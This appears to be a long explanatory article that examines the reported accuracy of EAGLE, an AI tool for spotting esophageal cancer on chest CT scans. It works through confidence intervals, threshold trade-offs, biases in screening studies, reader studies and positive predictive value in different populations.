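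The precision of the 90% depends on how many of the 11,500 patients had cancer. For a sensitivity p measured on n cancers, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That is about 2 percentage points either way with 1,000 cancers and 6 with 100. If most of the patients had no cancer, the margin for the 98.5% specificity is only about 0.2 points.

### EAGLE's results, test by test

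| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First large test on past hospital scans, early 2024 | about 85% | about 98% |
| External validation, about 11,500 patients | 90% | 98.5% |
| People with the precancerous lesion | 52.5% | – |
| Routine care, after further refinement | – | 99.2% |
| Low-dose version | 88.4% | – |
| Check-ups, 10,959 people without symptoms | – | 99.94% |

The early-2024 version missed about 15% of cancers and raised false alarms in about 2% of people without cancer. The article does not say which scans the developers added in the later rounds of refinement or whether they also changed the network. The false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.8%, a reduction of 60%. Some of that reduction could come from a difference in patients, since the article does not indicate that the developers ran both versions on the same people.

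The 52.5% for the precancerous lesion could come from as few as 40 patients, with 21 of them flagged. With a group that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 67%. Still, the software is clearly detecting some sign of the lesion. If it used the same threshold as in the external validation, it flagged people with the lesion 35 times as often as people without cancer. Doctors usually discover this lesion by endoscopy, so the test group consists of lesions that an endoscopist noticed. Fainter lesions may also be harder to find on CT.

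澎湃新闻 reports that the model reached the 99.2% specificity after large-scale refinement on real-world data. None of the Chinese launch reports gives the refined model's sensitivity in the same patients. Specificity alone is hard to judge, since software that never raises an alert has a specificity of 100%.

申 attributes the 88.4% to a "low-dose version" of EAGLE and calls it about equal to the standard version. That is fair, since the gap is only 1.6 points and chance alone could move the result by more than 4 points either way if 200 people in the test had cancer. 申 does not specify whether the scans were real low-dose scans or standard scans with added noise, which matters more than the gap. EAGLE's developers trained it on simulated noise, so a test on the same kind of noise would be easier than one on scans from a real lung cancer screening program.

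The check-up result implies about seven false alerts among 10,959 people. This group can't show what share of cancers EAGLE finds, because at China's average rate only one or two of its members would develop esophageal cancer within a year. That rate is about 14 new cases per 100,000 people a year.

The external validation may also combine groups in which EAGLE performs differently. Adenocarcinoma makes up a larger share of esophageal cancer in Australia than in China, and EAGLE probably learned mostly from squamous tumors. If 5% of the cancers in a test were adenocarcinomas and the software found only 60% of them, it could still reach 90% overall by finding 91.6% of the others. The Chinese launch reports don't include separate figures by country or tumor type.

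### Why the figures do not combine

凤凰网科技 lists 90%, 52.5% and 99.2% in one sentence, as if all three came from a single test. A reader would conclude that EAGLE finds 90% of cancers and raises false alarms in 0.8% of healthy people. The test that produced the 90% figure had a false alarm rate of 1.5%, nearly twice as high.

A simple model shows how much the threshold alone could matter. Suppose that EAGLE's scores follow a bell curve in people without cancer and another of the same width, centered higher, in people with cancer. Measure scores in standard deviations from the center of the lower curve, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a threshold t and a distance d between the two centers,

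Specificity = Φ(t)

Sensitivity = Φ(d − t)

A specificity of 98.5% requires t = 2.17. A sensitivity of 90% at that threshold requires d = 3.45. If d stays fixed and only the threshold moves, the model gives these results:

| Specificity | Threshold t | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.18 | 99% |
| 98.5% | 2.17 | 90% |
| 99.2% | 2.41 | 85% |
| 99.94% | 3.24 | 58% |

The 85% and 58% illustrate how pairing the best sensitivity from one test with the best specificity from another can describe a level of performance that no actual software has. They are not estimates of EAGLE's performance, because real scores won't follow two neat bell curves and refinement should have moved the curves further apart.

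EAGLE's threshold depends on how it is used. According to 申, the team tested it separately on everyday hospital scans and in screening people at high risk, where it runs in a high-sensitivity mode and the people it flags get priority for endoscopy. The 98.5% is the safest figure to quote beside the 90% because both come from the same test.

### Earlier software

Other teams had reached a sensitivity near 90% before EAGLE. Sui and colleagues used VB-Net, a network related to the U-Net, in their thickness-based software. They collected scans from 141 people with cancer and 273 without at a hospital in Jilin, in northeastern China, and set aside the scans of 42 people with cancer and 50 without for validation. They reported a sensitivity of 88.8% and a specificity of 90.9%. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people in groups of those sizes, so they may have counted something other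 than patients.

Lin and colleagues reached a sensitivity of 90% in 2024, at a specificity of 88%. They trained their software on 397 cancer patients and 250 healthy people from a hospital in Xiamen, then tested it on 100 cancer patients and 100 healthy people from another hospital of the same university. *Future prospects of deep learning in esophageal cancer diagnosis* reports that a third system, by Takeuchi and colleagues, detected 71.7% of cancers on CT at a specificity of 90.0%.

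| Software | People in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 people without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues | 92 | 88.8% | 90.9% | 91 |
| Lin and colleagues | 200 | 90% | 88% | 120 |
| EAGLE, external validation | about 11,500 | 90% | 98.5% | 15 |

EAGLE therefore improves on Lin and colleagues' software mainly in specificity. At a hospital that scans 200 people without esophageal cancer every day, software with 88% specificity would produce 24 false alerts a day, and software with 98.5% specificity would produce three. A radiology department could review three extra scans a day, but it would probably switch off software that produced 24 false alerts.

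Users could also give up the gain in specificity to get higher sensitivity. In the bell-curve model, lowering EAGLE's threshold until its specificity fell to 88% would let it find about 99% of the cancers in its external test. That figure is only roughly comparable to Lin and colleagues' 90%, because the two teams tested different patients.

The size of EAGLE's tests matters because a small test cannot establish a very high specificity. Lin and colleagues' software raised 12 false alarms among 100 healthy people, so its true specificity could plausibly lie anywhere between 80% and 93%. Even if it had raised none, its true false alarm rate could still have been as high as about 3%, because after n trials without an event, the upper limit for the event's rate is about 3/n (a rule of thumb called the rule of three). To show that software raises false alarms in fewer than 1% of healthy people,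 a developer needs to test it on at least several hundred of them.

### The effect of advanced tumors

Sensitivity depends on which tumors are in the test, an effect called spectrum bias. Large tumors are easier to find, so the same software has a higher sensitivity in a group of patients with advanced cancer than in a group with early cancer.

In Lin and colleagues' test, the software detected deeper tumors more often than shallower ones. Doctors grade the depth of an esophageal tumor from T1 to T4. A T1 tumor lies in the mucosa or the layer just beneath it, a T2 tumor has reached the muscle, a T3 tumor has grown through to the outer covering, and a T4 tumor has invaded neighboring structures. Of the 100 cancers in the test, 20 were T1 or T2, 79 were T3 or T4, and one had no recorded depth. The software's sensitivity was 65% for T1 and T2 tumors (13 of 20) and 96% for T3 and T4 tumors (76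 of 79).

With only 20 shallower tumors, the 65% could plausibly be anything from 43% to 82%. But the gap is large, and it means the overall 90% depended heavily on the advanced cases. If w is the share of T1 and T2 tumors in the test, then

Overall sensitivity = w × 65% + (1 − w) × 96%

| Share of T1 and T2 tumors | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 71% |

Sui and colleagues' results show the same pattern. They ran their software on a second set of scans, from 48 people without cancer and 52 people whose cancer the hospital's radiologists had missed. These tumors averaged 0.87 centimeters, compared with 1.53 centimeters in the validation set. Of the 47 tumors with a recorded depth, 38 (about 81%) were T1 or T2. Sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 69%, close to the 71% that the formula gives for Lin and colleagues' software with a similar mix. The programs differ,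 so this similarity may be a coincidence.

Specificity in this second set was 61%. Sui and colleagues counted suspicious places in the esophagus, and one person could have several, so this figure can't be compared directly with the share of healthy people whom EAGLE does not flag.

The Chinese launch reports do not break EAGLE's 90% down by tumor depth. The overall figure is consistent with a wide range of sensitivities for T1 and T2 tumors, which matter most. Suppose EAGLE finds 97% of T3 and T4 tumors. Its sensitivity for T1 and T2 tumors would be 62% if they made up a fifth of the cancers in the test, 74% if they made up three tenths, and 83% if they made up half.

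EAGLE found 52.5% of precancerous lesions, and cancers that have grown deeper should on average be easier to see. Its sensitivity for T1 tumors therefore probably lies between 52.5% and 90%. The 90% figure is likely too optimistic for a patient whose tumor a doctor could still remove through an endoscope.

The timing of the scans matters for the same reason. A CT taken during diagnosis shows a tumor already large enough to make the patient see a doctor, while one taken for a cough a year earlier would show a smaller tumor or none.

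### Radiologists with and without the software

Gefen reports that radiologists' accuracy jumped when they used EAGLE, but the Chinese launch reports give no figures for the increase. Sui and colleagues and Lin and colleagues each ran a reader study, an experiment that compares radiologists' accuracy with and without software. In both, three radiologists read a set of scans unaided, took a break meant to let them forget the cases, and then read the same scans with the software's marks.

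Lin and colleagues used the 200 scans from their main test and a three-month break. The radiologists did not know the study's purpose.

| Reader | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with software | Specificity alone | Specificity with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1, 5 years' experience | 86% | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Radiologist 2, 5 years' experience | 78% | 96% | 87% | 95% |
| Radiologist 3, 13 years' experience | 95% | 96% | 91% | 97% |

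On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 88%. The most experienced radiologist did better on both measures. With the software's help, that radiologist's sensitivity barely rose, but they made six fewer false alarms per 100 healthy people. One of the less experienced radiologists missed 22 cancers without the software and four with it.

This less experienced radiologist also did better with the software than the software did alone. The software missed ten cancers, and the radiologist must have found at least six of them. The radiologist must also have rejected at least seven of the software's 12 false alarms. Doctors and software apparently made different mistakes, which is the best reason to have a radiologist review each alert before anyone orders an endoscopy.

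Sui and colleagues obtained a much larger gain on their set of missed cancers. When the radiologists used the software after a 30-day break, their average sensitivity rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while their specificity changed little, from 76.2% to 74.3%. Their sensitivity without the software was much lower than that of the radiologists in Lin and colleagues' study, who found 86% of the cancers unaided.

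Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of scans. Sui and colleagues deliberately selected cancers that other radiologists had missed, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. Their result shows that software can find many overlooked tumors, but not how often radiologists overlook them in general, because the study left out every cancer that the hospital's radiologists had caught the first time.

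The radiologists in that study were also not told to look for esophageal cancer, as in everyday practice. In the second reading, the software drew green boxes around suspicious parts of the esophagus. A box shows where a tumor might be, but it also reminds the radiologist to check an organ that is easy to overlook on a lung scan. A written reminder alone might have produced some of the improvement. A comparison with radiologists who received only such a reminder would separate the two effects.

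In both experiments, radiologists always read the scans without the software first, so some of the improvement with it may reflect practice or memory of the scans. Researchers can avoid this by having half the radiologists start with the software. About half of the scans in each study also came from people with cancer. A radiologist who sees scans with cancer that often is likely to be more alert, and to trust the software's marks more, than one who might read hundreds of chest scans between esophageal cancers.

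### Healthy people as the comparison

Specificity also depends on who is tested. Lin and colleagues compared hospital patients who had cancer with people from health checkup centers. Men made up 90% of the cancer patients and 55% of the healthy people. In Sui and colleagues' validation set, the figures were 95% and 68%, and the cancer patients were about eight years older on average. If men or older people tend to have a slightly thicker esophageal wall, software that measures thickness would separate the groups partly by sex and age, and the results would overstate how well it detects cancer.

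Both teams also accepted cancer patients only if they had no other disease that thickens the esophageal wall, and discarded poor-quality scans, which made cancer easier to distinguish. In a hospital, the software would also have to read blurred scans and scans of people who have both a tumor and another such disease.

Benign disease probably explains much of the difference between EAGLE's own specificity figures. People at a check-up who have no symptoms are less likely than hospital patients to have an inflamed esophagus, a hernia or a benign growth. Suppose that EAGLE raises false alarms in 0.06% of people with a healthy esophagus, as at the check-ups, and that 5% of hospital patients have a benign condition of the esophagus. It would then have to flag about 29% of those with a benign condition to produce the overall false alarm rate of 1.5% in the external validation:

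0.95 × 0.06% + 0.05 × 29% ≈ 1.5%

This calculation assumes that both tests used the same version and threshold, which may not be true. But it shows that a model with a specificity of 99.94% can still give frequent false alarms in patients with reflux or trouble swallowing. For these patients, even the average over all hospital patients is probably too favorable.

For a hospital that wants to run EAGLE on all its chest scans, the 99.2% from routine care is therefore more informative than the 99.94%. Patients in routine care have the coughs, infections and chronic diseases that the hospital's own patients will have.

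### Cancers among people who never had endoscopy

To calculate sensitivity, researchers need to identify everyone in the test who has cancer. Pathology can confirm the disease in people who had a biopsy, but researchers do not perform endoscopies on 80,000 people to test a CT program. They therefore count most people without a diagnosis as healthy, although some may have an undetected tumor. The Chinese launch reports do not explain how EAGLE's developers confirmed that people were free of cancer.

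Such hidden tumors make software look better than it is if it tends to miss the same tumors that doctors miss. Let s be the true sensitivity, a the share of the flagged cancers that doctors eventually diagnose, and b the share of the unflagged cancers that they diagnose. The test then gives

Measured sensitivity = s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

If a and b are equal, the measured sensitivity is correct. But suppose the software flags 75% of all cancers, and doctors diagnose 90% of those and only 30% of the cancers it misses. The measured sensitivity is then 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.075), or 90% instead of 75%, because the calculation leaves out undiagnosed cancers.

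This error is called verification bias. In its classic form, doctors see the test result and send mainly the flagged patients for a definitive examination. A similar error can occur in a study of old scans, even though the doctors who made the diagnoses had not seen the software's result. Large tumors are more likely to trigger an alert and to cause the symptoms that lead to an endoscopy, while small ones may do neither.

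Following people after the scan reduces the problem. Sui and colleagues counted people as free of cancer if no esophageal cancer appeared in the next two years. Lin and colleagues state in their summary that endoscopy confirmed who was healthy in the training set, but their methods section instead describes two years of follow-up. At least some of the healthy people in the test probably had an endoscopy, because the paper lists small patches of misplaced stomach lining among the causes of false alarms, and doctors normally find these with an endoscope.

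Two years of follow-up should reveal most tumors that were already well developed at the time of the scan, if the researchers also learn of diagnoses made at other hospitals. That is too short for precancerous lesions. Most of the comparable lesions in the cohort that Han and Liu cite did not become cancer even over a much longer follow-up, so most people with an undiscovered lesion would still count as healthy after two years. If EAGLE flagged one of them, the researchers would count a correct alert as a false alarm.

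Undiagnosed cancers distort sensitivity far more than specificity. Suppose that 20 of the 10,959 people at check-ups had an undiagnosed tumor and that EAGLE flagged none of them. Its specificity would still round to 99.94%, because removing 20 people from a healthy group of nearly 11,000 barely changes it. Its sensitivity in that group would be zero. EAGLE's low false alarm rates are therefore more secure than its 90% sensitivity, which undiagnosed cancers could lower.

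Performing endoscopies only on patients the software flags can't reveal how many cancers it misses, even if every flagged patient agrees to the examination. In one hospital trial of EAGLE, doctors advised 16 people to have an endoscopy, and only three completed it. To count missed cancers, researchers would have to examine a random sample of people the software did not flag. If one in 1,000 of those people had an undiagnosed cancer, 5,000 endoscopies would find about five. At 20 to 30 minutes each, that is roughly a year of full-time work for one endoscopist, so such a study would be most practical where the disease is common.

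## Finding a tumor months before diagnosis

Gefen reports that EAGLE sometimes detected esophageal cancer months before diagnosis. Researchers can test such a claim by running the software on archived chest CTs that patients had for other reasons before they were diagnosed. If the software flags a scan from March and doctors diagnosed the cancer in November, an alert could have led to a diagnosis up to eight months earlier.

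Neither 申 nor the Chinese newspaper 新快报, in *继胰腺、胃、肠癌后，阿里达摩院发布食管癌筛查AI模型* (2026), reports how many of EAGLE's patients had older scans, how many of those scans it flagged, or how long before diagnosis they were taken. There may have been few patients with older scans. Daily Excelsior's *Chinese researchers develop AI model to spot early signs of stomach cancer* reports that the same kind of test of DAMO Academy's stomach cancer model used earlier scans from 11 patients, and that the model detected abnormalities two to 10 months before diagnosis. Even if it flagged all 11 patients, its true detection rate on such scans could plausibly be as low as 72%.

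### What a full test would report

The share of scans flagged should fall as the scans get older, because the tumors were smaller then. Suppose some software reads 100 older scans, with these invented results:

| Time before diagnosis | Older scans | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 1 to 2 years | 30 | 3 | 10% |

The developers could truthfully say that their software detects cancer up to two years before diagnosis, although it missed 90% of the tumors that early. Mayo Clinic announced that its pancreatic cancer software can help specialists detect the disease up to three years before diagnosis. That figure is also a maximum, so a patient can't tell from it how often the software gives that much warning.

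Scans from shortly before diagnosis also need careful interpretation because the patient may already have had symptoms. Swallowing usually gets worse over about half a year, and a CT two months before diagnosis could fall within that period. An AI alert would help such a patient, but a doctor asking about swallowing would help too.

The test also needs scans from people who never developed the disease, analyzed at the same threshold. Otherwise the developers could improve their result by lowering the threshold until the software flagged nearly everyone. They should also check that the software's outline on the old scan lies where the tumor later appeared, because flagging a fold in the upper esophagus doesn't count as early detection of a tumor near the stomach.

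Even a careful test includes only patients who had an earlier chest CT. These patients are probably more likely than others to smoke or have lung disease, while a farmer in a remote village may never have had a CT.

### The pneumonia scan

A tumor can leave a visible sign two years before diagnosis. One of Wang Qifeng's patients had an old pneumonia scan on which the wall of the esophagus was already too thick. The case is not direct evidence about EAGLE, because 申 does not mention anyone running the software on that scan.

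It also can't show how often this happens. Wang remembers this patient because the old scan showed something, whereas a doctor who sees a normal esophagus on an old scan has little reason to mention it. A specialist who saw 200 patients with older scans would find 40 such cases if one scan in five showed the tumor, and four if one in 50 did. Either way, he would have a memorable example. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to count every patient with an older scan, including those whose scans looked normal.

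### How much the months matter

How much it helps to find a tumor a few months earlier depends on how deeply it has grown into the wall of the esophagus. While it is still in the mucosa, a doctor can often remove it through an endoscope, and the patient keeps the esophagus. Once it grows into the layer beneath, cancer cells can travel through lymph vessels to lymph nodes that an endoscopist cannot reach. Doctors then usually recommend removing much of the esophagus, giving chemotherapy and radiation, or both. After the cancer has spread to distant organs, treatment rarely cures it.

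Precancerous lesions usually progress slowly, if at all. In the cohort that Han and Liu cite, about 2% of people with the most severe abnormalities developed squamous cancer each year, as did about 0.5% of those with moderate ones. For most people with such a lesion, finding it several months earlier would make no difference.

Patients whose tumors already cause symptoms have much less time. Wang's grandmother lived in Changzhi, a high-risk area in Shanxi province, and her tumor was about 5 centimeters across when doctors diagnosed it. She could eat again after the first treatment, but her esophagus later began to leak, and she died eight months after the diagnosis.

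Between these two stages, a cancer can grow for some time without symptoms. Data from endoscopic screening give a rough idea of how long. *Massive Endoscopic Screening for Esophageal and Gastric Cancers in a High-Risk Area* describes a program in Yangzhong county, in eastern China, where doctors examined 12,453 people from 2006 through 2012. They found esophageal cancer in 106 of them, or 0.85%. If new cancers appear at a steady rate,

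Share of people with a silent cancer ≈ new cases per person per year × average length of the silent stage in years

*Development of an Empirically Calibrated Model of Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* gives a yearly rate of 0.18% for people aged 45 to 69 in Hua County, Henan province, and 0.39% in three other high-risk areas. If Yangzhong's rate was in this range, the silent stage lasts about two to five years on average. It would be shorter if some of the 106 cancers would never have caused symptoms.

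An endoscopist has two to five years to find the tumor. Software that reads CT scans has less time, because the smallest tumors leave no visible trace on a scan. CT can spare a patient major surgery only if the tumor becomes detectable before it spreads beyond the mucosa. Wang's patient had at least two years of potential warning, but a tumor that had already thickened the wall noticeably may have been too deep to remove through an endoscope, though surgery might still have cured it.

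### Longer survival without a later death

Suppose a man will die of esophageal cancer in June 2031 whatever treatment he receives. Without the software, trouble swallowing leads to a diagnosis in June 2030, one year before his death. With the software, an alert on a chest CT leads to a diagnosis in June 2029, two years before his death. His survival after diagnosis doubles, but he dies on the same day. He only gains an extra year of knowing that he has cancer, perhaps with a year of side effects.

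This is lead-time bias, and it can noticeably change the statistics of a whole country. *Progression of precancerous lesions of esophageal squamous cell carcinomas* gives a five-year survival of 20.9% for the disease in China. If patients died at a constant rate after diagnosis, about 29% would still be alive after four years:

0.209^(4/5) ≈ 0.29

If patients died at a constant rate after diagnosis, diagnosing everyone one year earlier would raise five-year survival from 21% to 29% even if nobody lived longer. The real increase would be smaller, because the death rate is higher in the first years after diagnosis than in the fifth.

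The months Gefen mentions are also lead time. They show how much sooner treatment could start, but not whether patients would live longer as a result.

### Slow tumors and harmless ones

Screening finds a disproportionate number of slow-growing tumors. Suppose 100 people a year develop a fast tumor, which is detectable for six months before it causes symptoms, and another 100 develop a slow one, which is detectable for three years. Scanning everyone on any given day would find 50 fast tumors and 300 slow ones, even though equal numbers of people develop each kind.

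Screening tends to find slow tumors, and people with slow tumors tend to live longer with or without screening. Patients whose cancer was found by screening therefore seem to do better than other patients, an effect called length bias. It is likely to be strong in opportunistic screening, because people have a chest CT when they happen to get a cough or pneumonia rather than every six months. Wang's patient probably had a slow tumor, since two years passed between the visible thickening and the diagnosis.

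Some lesions grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else before they cause harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. In the cohort that Han and Liu cite, removing the lesion from 100 people with the most severe abnormalities would have prevented at most 16 cancers during the follow-up, and all 100 would have risked bleeding or a scar that narrows the esophagus. The balance of benefit and risk may be worse for hospital patients, who are often old or seriously ill and have less time left for a lesion to become dangerous.

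EAGLE finds about half of precancerous lesions, so overdiagnosis is a real possibility. Tests on old scans can't measure overdiagnosis because they include only patients who were eventually diagnosed with cancer.

### Deaths in endoscopic screening programs

About 98% of the esophageal cancers in the Yangzhong program were at an early stage, and 89% of all its cancer patients, including those with stomach cancer, were alive after five years. They survived longer than patients who went to a hospital because they felt ill. Better treatment of early tumors may explain some of this difference, but lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis would also increase it.

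Stomach cancer screening in South Korea is a closer parallel to opportunistic screening, because the endoscope has to pass through the esophagus to reach the stomach. *Association between the National Cancer Screening Programme (NSCP) for gastric cancer* followed 16,969 people with esophageal cancer. Those who had been screened for stomach cancer died of esophageal cancer at 0.65 times the rate of the others. The figure was 0.50 if their last screening was an endoscopy and 0.79 if it was an X-ray. But everyone in the study already had a diagnosis, so lead time could explain part of the benefit.

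A better method is to count deaths among everyone offered screening, whether or not they are diagnosed. An earlier diagnosis does not change this count unless it also prevents or postpones a death. In a Chinese cohort of 637,500 people that Han and Liu cite, deaths from upper digestive tract cancers were 57% lower among people who had an endoscopy than in the comparison group, and 31% lower among everyone invited, including those who did not come. The 31% figure is fairer, since people who accept an invitation may be healthier or more careful than those who refuse.

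Comparing death rates before and after a program starts would also be misleading. China's death rate from esophageal cancer has recently been falling by around 4.5% a year. At that pace, it would drop by 29% in 7.5 years even if the program had no effect.

Randomization deals with both problems. *Health‐related quality of life of esophageal cancer patients in daily life* appears to describe the trial that found a 22% reduction in deaths over 7.5 years. In the project it describes, which began in 2015, researchers enrolled 140,000 people at seven centers. Three of the centers, Wuwei, Linzhou and Cixian, are in high-risk areas, where the researchers planned to give everyone in the screening group an endoscopy. At the other four, doctors used a questionnaire to select about 30% of the screening group for endoscopy.

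The 22% reduction in deaths applies to the high-risk areas. Its margin of error runs from 9% to 34%, so a benefit is well established, though its size is uncertain. The figure also combines esophageal and stomach cancer. *Initial results from a multi-center population-based cluster randomized trial* explains that Chinese programs look for both because one endoscopy shows both organs. The reduction in deaths from esophageal cancer alone could be larger or smaller.

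Researchers began another randomized trial, called ESECC, in Hua County in January 2012. They assigned 334 villages to screening and 334 to a control group, according to *Cost-effectiveness of precision screening for esophageal cancer based on individualized risk stratification*. Villagers aged 45 to 69 in the screening group could have one endoscopy with iodine, which leaves abnormal patches unstained, and about 15,000 did. Han and Liu report that the endoscopies found mostly early-stage lesions, which is encouraging but does not show whether screening prevents deaths.

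### From endoscopy to CT

These results support the idea behind EAGLE, that finding esophageal cancer early can save lives, but they do not show that finding it by CT does, because endoscopists detect many lesions that EAGLE would miss. If the whole 22% reduction came from treating the lesions that endoscopists found, and EAGLE had flagged only 52.5% of the people with those lesions, as in its test on precancerous lesions, the reduction would have been about 12%. At EAGLE's 90% sensitivity for cancer, it would have been about 20%.

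Even 12% may be too optimistic for everyday use. The calculation assumes that everyone has a CT and that everyone with an alert has an endoscopy. It also attributes prevented stomach cancer deaths to EAGLE, which does not screen for stomach cancer.

The benefit would also be smaller where the disease is less common. Esophageal cancer is about five times as common in Linzhou as in China overall, according to *Profiles and Findings of Population-Based Esophageal Cancer Screening With Endoscopy in China*. The same percentage reduction would therefore prevent only about a fifth as many deaths per 1,000 people in an average region. In *Effectiveness of Risk-Adapted Upper Gastrointestinal Cancer Screening in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered the benefit proven in rural areas but said richer regions lacked good long-term evidence for programs that first select people at high risk,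 as EAGLE would.

The evidence applies least well to adenocarcinoma. Doctors monitor people with Barrett's esophagus with repeated endoscopies, but Han and Liu say nobody has established that this reduces deaths.

According to 新快报, Zhou Jian, a radiologist at Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center, said the next step is to link EAGLE's alerts to radiologists' reviews and endoscopy referrals, then study whether this finds more early lesions. Such a study could be fairly small, but one that measured deaths would have to be much larger. About 12 in every 100,000 people in China die of esophageal cancer each year, so a trial in people at average risk would need nearly 600,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in these deaths over five years. Recruiting older people in high-risk areas would make the trial much smaller.

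## How many alerts would be true

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, depends on both EAGLE's accuracy and how common cancer is among the people scanned.

### Counting the alerts

The formula for the PPV comes from counting people. Suppose N people have a scan and a share p of them have cancer. Software with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp then raises Se × N × p true alerts and (1 − Sp) × N × (1 − p) false ones. The PPV is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. Dividing the true alerts by the false ones instead gives a form that is easier to work with, in which N cancels:

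True alerts per false alert = p / (1 − p) × Se / (1 − Sp)

The factor p / (1 − p) is the odds of cancer before the scan, which depend only on the people scanned. An alert multiplies those odds by Se / (1 − Sp), which depends on the software. In EAGLE's external validation, this second factor was 0.90 / 0.015, or 60. If one person in 1,000 has cancer, an alert raises the odds only from 1:999 to 60:999, or about one true alert for every 17 false ones.

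The table applies EAGLE's reported accuracy to 100,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. The rate of 100 is an assumption.

| Accuracy figures used | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation (90%, 98.5%) | 90 | about 1,500 | 6% |
| Routine care (90%, 99.2%) | 90 | about 800 | 10% |
| Check-ups (88.4%, 99.94%) | 88 | about 60 | 60% |

Only the top row takes its sensitivity and specificity from the same test. The bottom row combines the low-dose version's sensitivity with the specificity from check-ups. If the true sensitivity in routine care were 85%, as in the bell-curve model, the share of true alerts would still be about 10%, but the software would miss 15 cancers instead of 10. At the check-up threshold, the model's 58% sensitivity would lower the share of true alerts from 60% to 49% and raise the number of missed cancers to 42.

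The absence of an alert lowers the chance that a person has cancer. With the external validation figures, about 98,400 people get no alert and 10 of them have cancer, or one in 9,800, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. This is reassuring for someone who feels well, but someone with trouble swallowing has a much higher risk to begin with and still needs an endoscopy.

### Seven false alerts

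The most favorable row in the table depends on very few false alerts. A specificity of 99.94% among 10,959 people means seven of them, since six would round to 99.95% and eight to 99.93%. In another group of the same size, chance alone could easily produce four or eleven.

The Poisson distribution describes this kind of variation in rare, independent events. If the software raises λ false alerts on average in a group of this size, the probability of exactly k false alerts is

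P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of false alerts runs from about 3 to 14, which corresponds to a specificity between 99.87% and 99.97%. If the expected number were 2.8, seven or more false alerts would occur in only about one in 40 such groups, and seven or fewer would be equally rare if it were 14.4.

Even this narrow range allows a fivefold difference in false alerts, from 26 to 131 among the 100,000 people in the example, so the share of alerts that are true could be anywhere from 40% to 78%. The external validation gives a much more precise estimate. If most of its 11,500 patients had no cancer, it produced roughly 170 false alerts, and chance could move its 6% share of true alerts only to about 5% or 7%.

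### A high-risk region and a low-rate country

Endoscopic screening in China gives a direct count of the cancers present in a high-risk population. In *Optimal starting age of endoscopic screening for esophageal cancer in China*, Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023) followed residents aged 40 to 69 in six high-risk areas. Between 2005 and 2012, 113,340 of them had an endoscopy. Doctors found 408 cancers (360 per 100,000 people) and 1,027 precancerous lesions (about 906 per 100,000).

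The United States has no such count. Joel Rubenstein, a gastroenterologist at the University of Michigan, asked the Los Angeles Times to picture 100,000 football fans in a stadium, four of whom will develop esophageal cancer this year. If EAGLE were as accurate as it was in the external validation, it would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them. But it could find more than four cancers, because some fans already have a tumor that won't cause symptoms until next year or later.

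The formula used above for Yangzhong gives a rough count of these tumors. *A note on the catch-up time method*, a paper on prostate cancer screening, describes the formula as long known. Nobody knows for certain how long the silent stage lasts, but *Impact of Barrett oesophagus diagnoses and endoscopies on oesophageal cancer survival*, a British cohort study, tried averages from two to seven years. Multiplying those averages by the 4.2 new cases per 100,000 people a year that SEER reports gives between 8 and 29 undiagnosed cancers per 100,000 Americans.

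| Group | Cancers per 100,000 | PPV, external validation | PPV, routine care | PPV, check-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk areas of China, ages 40–69 | 360 | 18% | 29% | 84% |
| Assumed example | 100 | 6% | 10% | 60% |
| United States, seven detectable years | 29 | 1.7% | 3% | 30% |
| United States, two detectable years | 8 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 11% |

So the same alert would be right nearly one time in five in a high-risk area of China, and between one time in 60 and one in 200 in the United States. The American estimates are probably too low for people who have chest CTs, because they cover all ages. According to SEER, 35% of American patients are 65 to 74 years old at diagnosis, but only about a tenth of the population is that age. In this age group, the alert would be right roughly 2% to 6% of the time. On the other hand, the estimates assume that EAGLE detects adenocarcinoma, the main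 type in the United States, as reliably as squamous cancer.

The 18% PPV for high-risk areas could also be too high, because screening finds smaller tumors than hospitals usually see. If EAGLE found only 65% of them, the PPV would drop to 14%. But the 18% doesn't count alerts for precancerous lesions, which are useful because a doctor can remove the lesions. If EAGLE flagged 52.5% of people with such lesions, as it did in its test, it would find 476 of them per 100,000 people in addition to 324 cancers. About 35% of its alerts would then be for a cancer or a precancerous lesion.

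### Where to set the threshold

EAGLE's developers designed it for two settings, and a missed tumor has different consequences in each. In a high-risk area that would otherwise offer everyone an endoscopy, a person whose tumor EAGLE misses may not get the endoscopy that would have found it. In routine hospital scans, nobody was looking for esophageal cancer, so a miss usually leaves the patient no worse off than without the software.

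Let C be the harm of a false alert and B the benefit of finding a cancer. Raising an alert at a given score is worthwhile if

p / (1 − p) × L > C / B

where L is how many times more common that score is in people with cancer than in people without it. If the disease is rarer, p is smaller, and only a more suspicious score justifies an alert.

In the bell-curve model, where d is the distance between the centers of the two curves, this rule gives the best threshold directly:

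t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)/p × C/B]

Suppose that finding one cancer is worth 100 false alerts in both settings, and take d = 3.45, the value that fits the external validation:

| | High-risk area | Routine scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 100,000 people | 360 | 30 |
| Best threshold t | 2.02 | 2.74 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 76% |
| False alerts per 100,000 people | about 2,200 | about 310 |
| Cancers missed per 100,000 people | 27 | 7 |

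These figures illustrate the rule and are not EAGLE's actual settings. Using the lower threshold for routine scans would find about five more cancers per 100,000 people but produce roughly 1,860 more false alerts. That is about 380 false alerts for each additional cancer, far above the 100 assumed to be acceptable in this example. If a miss also does more harm in the high-risk area because the scan replaces an endoscopy, the best threshold for that area is even lower.

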